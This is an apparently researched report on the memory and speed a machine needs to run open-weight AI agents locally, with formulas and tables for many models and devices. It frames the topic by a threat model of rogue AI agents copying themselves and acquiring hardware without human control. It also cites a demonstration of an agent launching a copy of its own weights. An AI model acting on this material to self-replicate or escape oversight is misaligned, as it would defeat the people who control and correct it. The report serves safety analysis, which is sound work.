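# The hardware needed to run capable AI agents outside data centers

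## What it takes to run an AI agent on one's own machine

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues from there, without a human stepping in at each turn. Most people use agents through a subscription, and the model runs in a data center that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another company controls. Many models can run elsewhere because their makers publish the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can run one of these open-weight models without asking permission. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, are usually closed, meaning that their makers don't publish the weights.

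People run agents at home for privacy, to save money or out of curiosity. The hardware they need also matters to AI safety because of a threat model set out by the evaluation organisation METR, in which a "rogue population" of AI agents runs, copies itself and obtains resources without any human controlling it. A rogue agent built on a closed frontier model would need stolen weights and a server big enough for them, while one built on an open model would need only a download and a machine that the model fits on.

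### The parts of a self-hosted agent

A model on its own takes in text, puts out text and stops. It has no loop and no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the company that runs the main site for sharing open models. The harness is the program that supplies the loop. It calls the model, carries out the tool requests in the model's output, feeds back the results and ends the run. Developers sum this up as "Agent = Model + Harness". United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness more broadly to include the stored state that lets an agent resume interrupted work.

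The model comes as one or more files. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's model team, Qwen, released in August 2026, has 27 billion weights, or parameters. Uncompressed weights usually take 16 bits each, in the BF16 number format. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but can reduce the quality of the output. Its degree is usually measured by the average number of bits per weight. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, offers Qwen3.8-27B as a 16.10 GB download, or a little under 5 bits per weight. A common format for compressed models is GGUF, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes as a single file with the weights and the metadata. The file contains everything a program needs to load the model, according to *gguf.md*, Debian's copy of the format's specification.

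Developers can also make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. Meta made Muse Glimmer, an open 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026, by distilling its larger model, Muse Spark.

Running a model requires an inference program, which loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic. The best known one for home machines is llama.cpp. The programmer Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023, when its main goal, according to Willison (2026), was to run a model on a MacBook at 4 bits per weight. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* explains how to set up a complete agent with a few commands. The first installs llama.cpp, the second downloads a 16.8 GB weights file and starts a server on the user's machine, and the third installs a harness such as Pi, OpenClaw or Hermes Agent. The user then points the harness to the server's local address. The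 server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, so the same harness can work with a local or remote model.

The phrase "running an agent on a laptop" is therefore ambiguous. The harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs on the user's machine, but it normally sends every prompt over the internet to OpenAI's models. In a self-hosted agent, the model also runs on the user's machine, and the model is the part that needs powerful hardware.

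Installation is routine enough for an agent to manage. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) shows an agent built on Muse Glimmer inspecting the machine, finding or making a compressed copy of its own weights, starting the llama.cpp server and checking that the server responds. Because a person requested this and wrote out the eight steps, the demonstration doesn't show whether an agent would do the same unasked, but it is good evidence that few technical obstacles remain.

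### One step of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through the loop. The steps are the same on a home machine, except for where the model runs. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools and their formats, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and, at the end, the user's request. The inference program splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens that the model can take into account at one time are its context. Every model has a maximum context size, called the context window. For Qwen3.8-27B, it is 262,144 tokens without special settings.

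The model then reads the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill, and stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Computing power usually limits the speed of prefill because the processor handles many tokens at once. In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) explains that for every new token, the processor has to read the full weights and the current cache from memory, while doing comparatively little arithmetic with them. Decode speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read from memory each second. Meta timed Muse Glimmer at 74.9 tokens a second on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. Reading the model's 16.8 GB file once per token at that rate requires roughly 1,260 GB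 a second.

Data centers often run prefill and decode on different machines. *HyPAIC* (2026) points out that a personal computer often has to do both. New hardware does not help the two phases equally. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* cites figures from Gholami and colleagues according to which peak computing power triples every two years, while memory bandwidth grows only 1.6-fold.

In Bolin's example, the model outputs some reasoning and then a tool call, a short structured text that requests a command to print README.md. While the harness runs the command, the hardware that runs the model may sit idle. *EdgeAgent* (Long, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists this stall among the three main bottlenecks for groups of agents on a personal device. The harness then adds the tool call and the file's contents to the old prompt and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the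 model writes an ordinary message with no tool call.

The context therefore grows with each step. If each step added 1,000 tokens and the inference program reread the whole context every time, it would have processed about 5 million tokens by the hundredth step (1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 100,000), for a context of only 100,000. Bolin describes the remedy, which is to begin each new prompt with the old one unchanged so that the program can reuse its earlier computation and read only the new text. Even a small change to the old text can prevent this reuse. An early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which forced the model to process old text again. Such a bug would cause a much longer delay on a slow machine than in a data center.

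Reusing the cache saves time but not memory. The cache grows in proportion to the combined length of the input and output, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). A small machine is therefore most likely to run out of memory on long-horizon tasks, which take an agent many dependent steps and often more than a hundred tool calls. When the context gets too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the conversation with a shorter list of items that represents it.

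### Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model stores many blocks of parameters, called experts (DeepSeek-V3 has 256), and uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B is named for its roughly 26 billion total and 4 billion active parameters.

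A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, because the model can use different experts for each token and all of them must be quickly accessible. A machine can keep some experts on disk, but loading them from there slows the model down. Ma and Patterson give approximate speeds of 4 GB per second for a flash card and 51 GB per second for a single module of ordinary computer memory.

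A model's speed depends mostly on how many active parameters it has, because the processor has to read them for each token during decode. At the same number of bits per weight, Gemma 4 26B A4B takes up nearly as much memory as Qwen3.8-27B but uses only about a seventh as many weights for each token. The speed-up is less than sevenfold because the processor also has to read the cache, and because the many tokens of a prompt together use most of the experts during prefill.

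Ma and Patterson argue that a mixture-of-experts design improves quality for a modest increase in training cost but makes inference harder, because it needs more memory and more communication between chips. A data center can spread that load over many processors. A single graphics card usually runs out of memory first, so dense models of about 30 billion parameters are still of interest for home use.

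### Where an agent can run

Phones are the smallest hosts. Ma and Patterson write that phones run models with far fewer weights and shorter contexts than data centers do, and that they have little energy available. A laptop has more memory, but the model shares it with other open programs. On a MacBook with Apple's M4 Max chip, Meta measured 23.7 tokens a second for the same compressed Muse Glimmer that reached 74.9 on the RTX 5090. Meta used a different inference program on each machine, so the hardware may not account for the whole difference.

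A gaming graphics card has a processor for parallel arithmetic and its own fast memory. Meta prepared one build of Muse Glimmer for cards with 24 GB of memory and a larger one for cards with 32 GB. Any part of the model that does not fit on the card has to go into the computer's slower main memory.

Some desktops, as well as Apple's laptops, have a single pool of memory for the main processor and the graphics processor. A large pool can hold models that are too big for any gaming card, but the two processors also share its bandwidth. Long and colleagues measured this on an Apple M4, a chip with a peak bandwidth of 120 GB a second. The graphics processor alone read a large matrix of weights at 96.7 GB a second, and using both processors brought no improvement, at 95.4 GB a second. The largest models no longer fit on a single deskside workstation, even an expensive one, so NVIDIA's *DGX Station*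 (2026) includes a guide to serving the open model GLM-5.3 on two of the company's workstations.

Rented servers are in data centers, but the tenant chooses what runs on them, which is what would matter for a rogue population. Hugging Face estimates that one rented H100, a data-center graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, is enough to run Muse Glimmer uncompressed.

The largest host is a group of machines connected over the internet, each holding part of a model too big for any one of them. The machines have to exchange small messages for every token the model generates, so latency matters more than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson make this argument about machines inside a data center, and latency between homes is far higher.

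### Fitting, running fast enough and being competent

LM Studio lists 16 GB of memory as the minimum for Qwen3.8-27B, but the download alone is 16.10 GB. A machine with 16 GB may load the model, though it would have almost no memory left for the operating system or for the context an agent needs on a long task.

The memory a model needs is mostly its number of parameters times the bits per weight, plus the cache and some working space. Speed has to be measured, and the result applies only to the machine, inference program and context length tested. Meta's figure of 74.9 tokens a second is not enough to work out how long a task of a hundred tool calls would take. Competence has to be tested on tasks, and the score reflects the whole agent, including the harness around the model. Qwen's own published coding scores for Qwen3.8-27B mostly come from tests with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code,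 and a context window of about 256,000 tokens, which is more than many home machines can handle. Controlled experiments that compare a compressed or distilled model with the original on the same tasks are a better guide to how much performance is lost on a small machine.

Home set-ups also fail in ways that have little to do with the model. Gerganov wrote in March 2026 that what users of local models observe is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way" somewhere between the harness and the inference program. Meta warns that when Muse Glimmer runs out of context in the middle of an answer, the server returns no answer and reports no error, and an evaluation counts the missing answer as wrong. A poor result from a local agent can therefore understate the model's ability, and a home user can get worse results than the developer's benchmark suggests. Still, by June Gerganov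 was using Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of Qwen3.8-27B, almost daily for what he called "small mundane tasks".

Each kind of evidence about host machines leaves a different gap. The number of graphics cards, or their price per hour, can be used to estimate the maximum number of copies of an agent that could run at once, but most of those cards belong to people who have not offered them for use. Trials of distributed networks show whether connected machines can run a model when their owners cooperate. When researchers test whether an agent can copy its model to another machine, they choose the machine and its defences. An estimate of the number of rogue agents has to combine all of this evidence, and a guess about any part makes the total less certain.

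## How much memory a capable agent needs

Whether a machine can host an agent at all depends first on its memory, and most of the answer is arithmetic:

memory = parameters × bits per weight / 8 + key-value cache + working overhead

The first term is the size of the weights. Dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes, so a billion parameters take 2 GB at 16 bits per weight and 0.5 GB at 4. The key-value cache is small when a task begins and grows with each step. Working overhead is whatever else the inference program keeps in memory, such as buffers and temporary values for the tokens it is processing. A model's published architecture is enough to calculate the size of the weights and the cache, but the overhead depends on the inference program and its settings, so people mostly use a rule of thumb. The online calculator behind APXML's *Inkling-Small* allows 2.5 GB for overhead.

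### The weights

Qwen3.8-27B has 27.78 billion parameters, according to FriendliAI, a company that serves open models. At two bytes each, they should take 55.56 GB, which matches the 55.6 GB size of the uncompressed BF16 checkpoint. The checkpoint includes an image-processing component and a module that predicts several tokens at once, neither of which a text-only agent needs.

In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) published compressed text-only files of the same model. They take 10.1 GB at 3.0 bits per weight, 8.4 GB at 2.5 and 6.8 GB at 2.0, though the smallest does worse than the original on long tasks. Vision adds 0.9 GB. The text-only sizes match the formula because Kim calculates bits per weight by dividing all the bits in the file, including those that don't store weights, by the number of parameters in the text model (about 26.9 billion).

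A "4-bit" file normally takes more than 4 bits per weight, because it also stores a scale for each small group of weights, which is needed to turn the compressed codes back into numbers. FriendliAI compares two such formats. NVFP4 has a one-byte scale for every 16 weights, so it takes about 4.5 bits per weight, while a common integer format has a two-byte scale for every 128 weights and takes about 4.1. For the roughly 24 billion weights that FriendliAI compressed, the difference is about 1 GB.

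Developers also leave some weights uncompressed to protect quality. FriendliAI's *Why this one is bigger than other 4-bit builds* describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B in which three quarters of the layers keep part of their weights at 16 bits, which adds roughly 7 GB. That can make the model too big for a home user's graphics card.

The gap between the memory a model's bit label implies and the memory it needs grows with model size. Inkling, an open mixture-of-experts model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters. mlx-community's *Inkling MLX* lists 329 GB for the 2-bit version, about 454 GB for the 3-bit version and about 560 GB for the 4-bit version. These sizes work out to 2.7, 3.7 and 4.6 bits per weight, so an estimate based on the labels would be 70 to 90 GB too low.

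### The cache

In a layer with full attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, the cache stores two lists of numbers: a key, used for this comparison, and a value, which holds the information the model retrieves. A layer does this in several parallel units called heads.

The model card that Qwen published for Qwen3.8-27B gives all the numbers needed. The model has 64 layers in a repeating pattern of four, and only the last layer of each four uses full attention. That makes 16 layers with a growing cache. Each has 4 key-value heads with 256 numbers per head, and an uncompressed cache uses 2 bytes per number:

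2 (key and value) × 16 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes per token

Kim reports a median context of 92,000 tokens on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks that take about 150 tool calls on average. At that length the cache takes 6.0 GB. At the model's normal maximum of 262,144 tokens it takes 17.2 GB, compared with 10.1 GB for the 3-bit weights. The cache alone would then exactly fill a card sold as 16 GB, because such cards hold 2^34 bytes, or 17.2 GB. Qwen also describes how to extend the context to a million tokens, which would increase the cache to about 65 GB, more than the uncompressed weights take.

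Long contexts are common with this model because, by default, it keeps its reasoning from all earlier messages. Qwen recommends this for agents because it helps the model make consistent decisions.

The model saves a great deal of memory by keeping a full cache in only some of its 64 layers. If all of them kept one, each token would take up 262,144 bytes, and the cache would take up 24 GB at 92,000 tokens and 69 GB at the maximum. The model also saves memory within each attention layer, where 24 query heads, the units that do the comparing, share 4 key-value heads. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) states that such sharing shrinks the cache in proportion to the number of heads, in this case sixfold. Without either saving, a 92,000-token context would need about 145 GB, and the agent would not fit on a gaming card however much its weights were compressed.

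The other 48 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which replaces the record for each token with a summary that stays the same size however long the task gets. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains how a close relative, Kimi Delta Attention, updates its summary. For each new token, the layer looks up the value already stored under the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes only the difference. Older information that is no longer useful fades. If each of the 48 value heads in a Qwen layer keeps a 128 by 128 matrix, the summaries for the whole model take up about 75 MB at 16 bits, as much as the full-attention layers need for 1,152 tokens.

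Generic calculators can miss this kind of saving. APXML's calculator gives a cache of 168 KB per token for Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter model. That is exactly 4,096 bytes for each of the model's 42 layers, so it seems to count a full cache for every layer. According to *Inkling Small MXFP4*, the notes to a compressed version, the model mixes full attention with local attention that covers only 512 tokens. The true figure for a long task should therefore be lower.

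Storing the cache with fewer bits would also save memory, and 8 bits per number would halve its size. Kim plans to do this so that long contexts fit on 16 GB cards.

Agents on the same machine can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. With the 3-bit file, a 32 GB card has room for three agents, each holding 92,000 tokens of context (10.1 + 3 × 6.0 ≈ 28 GB).

### A small mixture-of-experts model

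Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, has 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them for each token. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, says the weights take about 20 GB, which works out to 6.1 bits per weight. At the same number of bits per weight, the model would be only slightly smaller than Qwen3.8-27B, since using fewer parameters for each token saves no memory. Thinking Machines did save memory by pruning, or deleting, experts. IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先* reports that the company kept the 128 most used of the original 384 experts in each layer.

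The cache is harder to work out because Inkling 2 Mini is a looped model. It has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times for each token, which makes 48 passes through a layer. The simplest implementation keeps a separate cache for every pass, so it needs twice as much cache memory as it would if each layer ran once. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) tests keeping only the cache from each layer's last pass. In small looped models, this worked straight away with Kimi Delta Attention, but with another memory-saving type of attention it failed as the models got bigger. Thinking Machines asks for a Mac with at least 32 GB, which leaves about 12 GB for the cache, the overhead and everything else on the computer.

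### Models with a trillion parameters or more

Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total and 52 billion active parameters for its open model Mistral Large 4. Its weights would take 2,100 GB at 16 bits each and about 590 GB at 4.5 bits. When Inkling came out, the most memory available in a single Mac was 512 GB, according to mlx-community's *Inkling NVFP4 mlx*, so an ordinary 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would not fit. A version at a true 3.0 bits per weight would take 394 GB. A "3-bit" version with the same overhead as Inkling's would take nearly 490 GB, which would fit but leave little room for the context.

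Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is too large for any such machine. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, in a format that adds one scale for every 32 weights and so takes about 4.25 bits per weight. The released weights therefore need roughly 1,490 GB, which already reflects the easy fourfold saving from 16 bits to 4. Fitting them into 512 GB would require compressing them to less than 1.5 bits per weight.

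Kimi K3's cache is small for a model of its size. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, and the other 24 use latent attention, which stores one short compressed list per token instead of the full keys and values that other models store. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that this list has 576 numbers in two earlier Kimi models. If Kimi K3 uses the same size, each token takes 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes, less than half of what it takes in Qwen3.8-27B, a model a hundred times smaller. Kimi K3's full window of about a million tokens would then need 29 GB, and the weights would account for nearly all the memory the model needs.

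### A claim of 145 billion parameters in 29 GB

Edge0 (2026), a developer of models for phones and laptops, announced that its model Edge0-145B runs on a laptop using at most 29 GB of memory (28 GB elsewhere in the announcement). If that memory held all 145 billion parameters, each would have 29 × 8 / 145 = 1.6 bits, with nothing left for the cache. This would be remarkable, since Kim's file already loses ability at 2.0 bits.

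Edge0's own description suggests instead that the model uses ordinary compression and is spread across three kinds of storage. The inference program keeps the most-used experts in the graphics processor's memory. A library of experts of about 40 GB sits in the computer's main memory, and about 48 GB of what Edge0 calls vocabulary data stays on the solid-state drive until the model needs it. Together, the library and the vocabulary data take up 88 GB, or an ordinary 4.9 bits per parameter.

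The library alone is bigger than 29 GB, so that figure can't be the total. It most likely counts only the graphics processor's memory, in which case a PC with a separate card would need about 69 GB of graphics and main memory combined, plus the space on the drive. It is less clear how this works on a MacBook Pro, which Edge0 names as a suitable machine, because its two processors share one pool of memory. The Mac version may leave more of the experts on the drive. Edge0 did this with an earlier 8-billion-parameter model for phones, which has 4.2 GB of weights but keeps less than 1 GiB (1.07 GB) in memory at a time. The company's 35-billion-parameter phone model uses 2.5 GB of memory, which is less than one bit per parameter, so most of that model must also be stored outside memory.

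Edge0 also saves space by having each group of 64 experts share two large matrices. If the 145 billion parameter count includes those matrices once for every expert, the model stores fewer numbers than its name suggests, and the figures for memory per parameter are too low. All of these measurements come from Edge0's internal tests. The technique is plausible, though it makes the model somewhat slower.

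### What fits in 8 to 512 GB

The table applies the formula to common memory sizes. It treats 1 GB as a billion bytes, although memory sold as 16 GB holds about 17.2 billion, and leaves the extra 7 percent for overhead. This leaves little room on a 16 GB card, where APXML's 2.5 GB of overhead would shorten the longest context by about 20,000 tokens. A laptop or desktop with a single pool of memory also has to fit the operating system in it.

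Two models in the table are new. According to the cloud company Vultr, Qwen3.8 Flash Next has 125 billion parameters, plus 51 billion in a lookup table for short sequences of tokens and 4 billion for predicting several tokens at once. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, according to Razzaq's *Thinking Machines Releases Inkling 2 Small, a 594B MoE With 17B Active*. The table gives calculated sizes for these two models and Mistral Large 4, and published file sizes for the others.

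| Memory | Qwen3.8-27B, with the longest context that fits | Mixture-of-experts models whose weights fit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 2.0 bits (6.8 GB): 18,000 tokens | Edge0's 8-billion-parameter model (4.2 GB) |
| 16 GB | 3.0 bits (10.1 GB): 90,000 tokens; 2.5 bits (8.4 GB): 116,000 tokens | No larger model from this section |
| 24 GB | LM Studio's file (16.1 GB): 120,000 tokens | Inkling 2 Mini (20 GB), with 4 GB left over |
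| 32 GB | LM Studio's file: 242,000 tokens; 3.0 bits: the full 262,144 | Inkling 2 Mini, with 12 GB left over |
| 128 GB | Uncompressed (55.6 GB): the full 262,144 | Qwen3.8 Flash Next at 4.5 bits (101 GB) |
| 512 GB | Uncompressed, with room for about 26 full contexts | Inkling 2 Small at 4.5 bits (334 GB); Inkling, "2-bit" version (329 GB); Mistral Large 4 at 3.0 bits (394 GB) |

An 8 GB card can load Qwen3.8-27B, but has room for only 18,000 tokens of context, a fifth of the median on DeepSWE. Long tasks start to become possible at 16 GB, but only barely, since half of DeepSWE's contexts are longer than the median. With 24 GB, the model doesn't need extreme compression. Between 32 and 128 GB, the extra memory mostly makes room for larger mixture-of-experts models, though model sizes don't always match the memory available. The compressed Inkling-Small, for example, takes 163 GB, too much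 for a 128 GB desktop.

A model that fits in memory may still work poorly. *GLM-5.2 MaxMin108*, from turintech, is a version of a 753-billion-parameter model for a single 128 GB desktop. To shrink the model to 108 GB, turintech kept only 108 of the 256 experts in each layer and applied quantization. The smaller model runs, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 87 percent to 63 percent.

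## How fast a local agent can work over a long task

An agent that fits in memory may still be too slow to be useful. Because the processor reads the active weights and the cache for every token, memory bandwidth puts a ceiling on decode speed:

highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (bytes of active weights + bytes of cache)

A local agent's maximum speed drops as the task goes on because the cache grows. Real machines run slower than this maximum, and how much slower depends on the inference program as much as on the hardware.

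### The ceiling and the measured speed

Kim timed the compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card whose memory bandwidth Nvidia rates at 1,792 GB a second. The 3-bit file takes 10.1 GB, and a context of 4,096 tokens adds 0.27 GB of cache. The card has to read all 10.37 GB for each token it generates, which limits it to about 173 tokens a second. Kim measured 89. With a context of 65,536 tokens, the cache takes 4.3 GB, which lowers the limit to 124 tokens a second, and Kim measured 71.

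Timings for the smaller files help explain the shortfall. At the short context, the 10.1 GB file takes 11.2 milliseconds per token and the 6.8 GB file takes 8.9, so each extra gigabyte of weights adds about 0.7 milliseconds. The long context adds 4.0 GB of cache and 2.8 milliseconds, which is the same rate. The card therefore seems to read at around 1,420 GB a second, roughly 80 percent of its rating. Each token takes another 4 milliseconds regardless of how much the card reads, probably for starting the many small operations in 64 layers, updating the Gated DeltaNet summaries and picking the next token.

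Because each token takes a fixed 4 milliseconds plus 0.7 milliseconds per gigabyte, compression speeds up the model less than it shrinks it. Going from 3 bits to 2 cuts the file by a third but raises the speed by only a quarter. The same formula gives an estimate of 65 tokens a second at 92,000 tokens of context and 43 at the model's maximum of 262,144.

Apple's comparison of two generations of its laptop chip tests the role of bandwidth more directly. The M5 reads memory at 153 GB a second, 28 percent faster than the M4's 120. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple shows how much faster the M5 runs local LLMs* (2025), the M5 generated tokens 19 to 27 percent faster across six models, both dense and mixture-of-experts. The chips differ in other ways, but the gain is close to what the formula predicts.

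### The cost of reading the context

Prefill depends on arithmetic instead. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, so the work is about 2 × parameters × tokens. For 27 billion parameters and 92,000 tokens:

2 × 27 × 10^9 × 92,000 ≈ 5 × 10^15 operations

Attention in the 16 full-attention layers of Qwen3.8-27B adds about 1.7 × 10^15 operations at 92,000 tokens. That number grows with the square of the context length, and at 262,144 tokens attention takes about as many operations as the rest of the computation.

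A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, gives timings for a 20.8 GB version of the model on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop with 128 GB of shared memory. The machine read prompts at 829 to 877 tokens a second with up to about 10,000 tokens of context. At 850 tokens a second, reading a 92,000-token context would take 108 seconds, or somewhat longer with the added time for computing attention.

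Reading the full context is bearable once, but not at every tool call. Suppose an agent's context grows evenly to 92,000 tokens over 150 tool calls, or about 613 tokens per call. If the program reread everything at each call, it would process 6.9 million tokens, and the Spark would spend more than two and a quarter hours on prefill alone. With a reusable cache, the program only has to read each new tool result, because the tokens the model wrote are already in the cache. If tool results make up half of the context, the Spark would read 46,000 tokens, which would take 54 seconds over the whole task.

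The ratio is similar in practice. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, lists 9.87 billion input tokens and 128 million output tokens for its full set of evaluations of Qwen3.8-27B, or 77 input tokens for each output token. On a machine without a working cache, an agent with this ratio would spend most of its time rereading earlier input.

Qwen3.8-27B's cache is harder to reuse when the harness has changed earlier text. In the full-attention layers, the program can drop the entries after the change and keep the rest. The Gated DeltaNet layers keep only a running summary, which can't be restored to an earlier token without a saved copy from before the change. Each copy takes about 75 MB. Without one, the program has to reprocess the text from the beginning, which would take the Spark nearly two minutes near the end of the task.

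### Fewer active weights

A mixture-of-experts model raises the ceiling on speed because it reads fewer weights per token. *Sovereign AI on a Desktop*, a personal blog post, gives the DGX Spark's bandwidth as 273 GB a second. At that bandwidth, the ceiling for the 20.8 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, is about 13 tokens a second. MiniMax M2.5 has 229 billion parameters and takes up 95 GB, but it uses only 10 billion parameters per token, or about 4.1 GB, so its ceiling is 66 tokens a second. The post reports 24 tokens a second for MiniMax M2.5 on a DGX Spark, which is still faster than the much smaller Qwen model can run there without other speedups.

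MiniMax M2.5 reached only 36 percent of its ceiling. In other comparisons too, speed rises by much less than active weights fall. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* lists 170 tokens a second for the mixture-of-experts model, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, and 48 for the dense one. The mixture-of-experts model is 3.5 times as fast and uses a ninth as many weights per token, although the companies hosting the two models may use different hardware. In *Measured Performance*, SearchBlox timed software it sells on servers with 32 virtual processors and no graphics card. A 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model ran at 13 to 19 tokens a second, and a 27-billion-parameter model ran at 6.5.

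Inkling 2 Mini should gain a lot from this. IT之家 reports that it uses 5.4 billion weights per token, counting its repeated layers. At 6.1 bits each, those weights take up 4.1 GB, so the model's maximum speed on a Spark is about five times that of Qwen3.8-27B. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives both models an overall score of 20 points on its Intelligence Index.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

During decode, most of the processor's arithmetic units are idle. At 13 tokens a second, Qwen3.8-27B needs about 7 × 10^11 operations a second, less than 2 percent of what the Spark achieved in prefill. Speculative decoding uses the idle units. A small draft model, or an extra module inside the main one, predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the predictions in a single pass, reading its weights only once. It keeps the predictions up to the first one it rejects and replaces that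 one with its own token. With a proper acceptance rule, the text is as good as if the main model had generated every token itself.

The Spark timings for Qwen3.8-27B include this technique, with three guesses per pass. The machine generated 22 tokens a second with an empty context and 17 to 18 with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of context, all above the ceiling of 13 without guessing. A user replying to the *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound* post ran the model at 8 bits on an M5 Mac and reported 17 to 18 tokens a second without guessing, about 26 with the model's built-in module and 38 to 50 with a separate draft model. Reading 27 GB of weights 17 times a second takes about 460 GB a second, three times the bandwidth of the basic M5, so the Mac must have had one of the faster versions of the chip.

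Speculative decoding can make even a much larger dense model usable. *Performance report*, another post on Nvidia's forum, describes running Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters, on one Spark. The model generated about 2 tokens a second in llama.cpp, and 7 to 9 in another inference program with EAGLE, a speculative decoding method. Without speculative decoding, the maximum at 4.5 bits per weight would be 3.8 tokens a second.

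The gain depends on how predictable the text is. Code that repeats earlier code is easier to guess than new reasoning. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less because the guessed tokens may need different experts, and the processor then has to read more weights to check them.

### A whole task on different machines

Kim reports that a DeepSWE task takes 50 minutes on average, with 150 tool calls and a median context of 92,000 tokens. That is 20 seconds per call, including the time the tools take, for instance to run a test suite. Kim's own tests had a three-hour limit per task.

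On a local machine, the time spent writing varies most. The table assumes that the context ends at 92,000 tokens and that the model wrote half of them, or 46,000. The model's real share could be anything up to nearly all of them, which would nearly double the times. The times exclude running tools and prefill, and most of the speeds come from short contexts, so a real task would take longer.

| Machine | Model | Measured tokens a second | Time to write 46,000 tokens |
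|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | Qwen3.8-27B, 3.0 bits | 71 to 89 | 9 to 11 minutes |
| RTX 5090 | Muse Glimmer, 16.8 GB | 74.9 | 10 minutes |
| M5 Mac | Qwen3.8-27B, 8 bits, with a draft model | 38 to 50 | 15 to 20 minutes |
| M5 Mac | Qwen3.8-27B, 8 bits, no guessing | 17 to 18 | 43 to 45 minutes |
| M4 Max MacBook | Muse Glimmer, 16.8 GB | 23.7 | 32 minutes |
| DGX Spark | Qwen3.8-27B, 20.8 GB, three guesses | 17 to 22 | 35 to 45 minutes |
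| DGX Spark | Mistral Medium 3.5, EAGLE | 7 to 9 | 85 to 110 minutes |
| Server without a graphics card | 27-billion-parameter model | 6.5 | 2 hours |

Kim's file should run at about the same speed on the RTX 5090, a gaming card, as on the RTX PRO 6000, because the two cards have the same memory bandwidth and belong to the same generation. It will be slower on other cards because Kim wrote the inference program for that one generation. On cards older than Nvidia's Ampere series, the program runs on the main processor instead.

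Shared-memory machines are a few times slower than the best gaming cards. This may not matter much for an agent that works unattended, since 45 minutes of writing is well within Kim's three-hour limit. It matters more to people who are waiting for the agent. One user on the Nvidia forum called the dense Qwen model "painfully slow" on a Spark compared with mixture-of-experts models. In the original poster's tool-use test, the median turn took 8.2 seconds. At that pace, 150 turns would take about 20 minutes, though turns late in a long task would be slower.

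Laptops with similar hardware are now on sale. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, ran a 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B as an office agent on an ASUS laptop with Nvidia's new RTX Spark N1X chip and 128 GB of shared memory. The agent searched 29 made-up company documents to settle 12 cases, such as whether a contract amendment had taken effect, and had at most 14 turns for each case. An average DeepSWE task takes more than ten times as many tool calls, so slow decoding would matter far less in these office cases.

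Apple's M5 iPad Pro, a fanless tablet, gives an optimistic estimate of how fast a phone could run an agent. MacStories' *I Finally Tested the M5 iPad Pro’s Neural-Accelerated AI* reports that it read a 10,000-token prompt in 18 seconds with a 4-bit, 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 81 seconds on the M4 iPad. Token generation was only 1.5 times faster, because the new chip mainly speeds up arithmetic. At the M5's memory bandwidth of 153 GB a second, the 6.8 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B, with an average of 3 GB of cache, could write at most 16 tokens a second. The 46,000 tokens would take at least 49 minutes. The agent would also need nearly 13 GB of memory by the end of the task, and this is the version of the model that does worse on long tasks.

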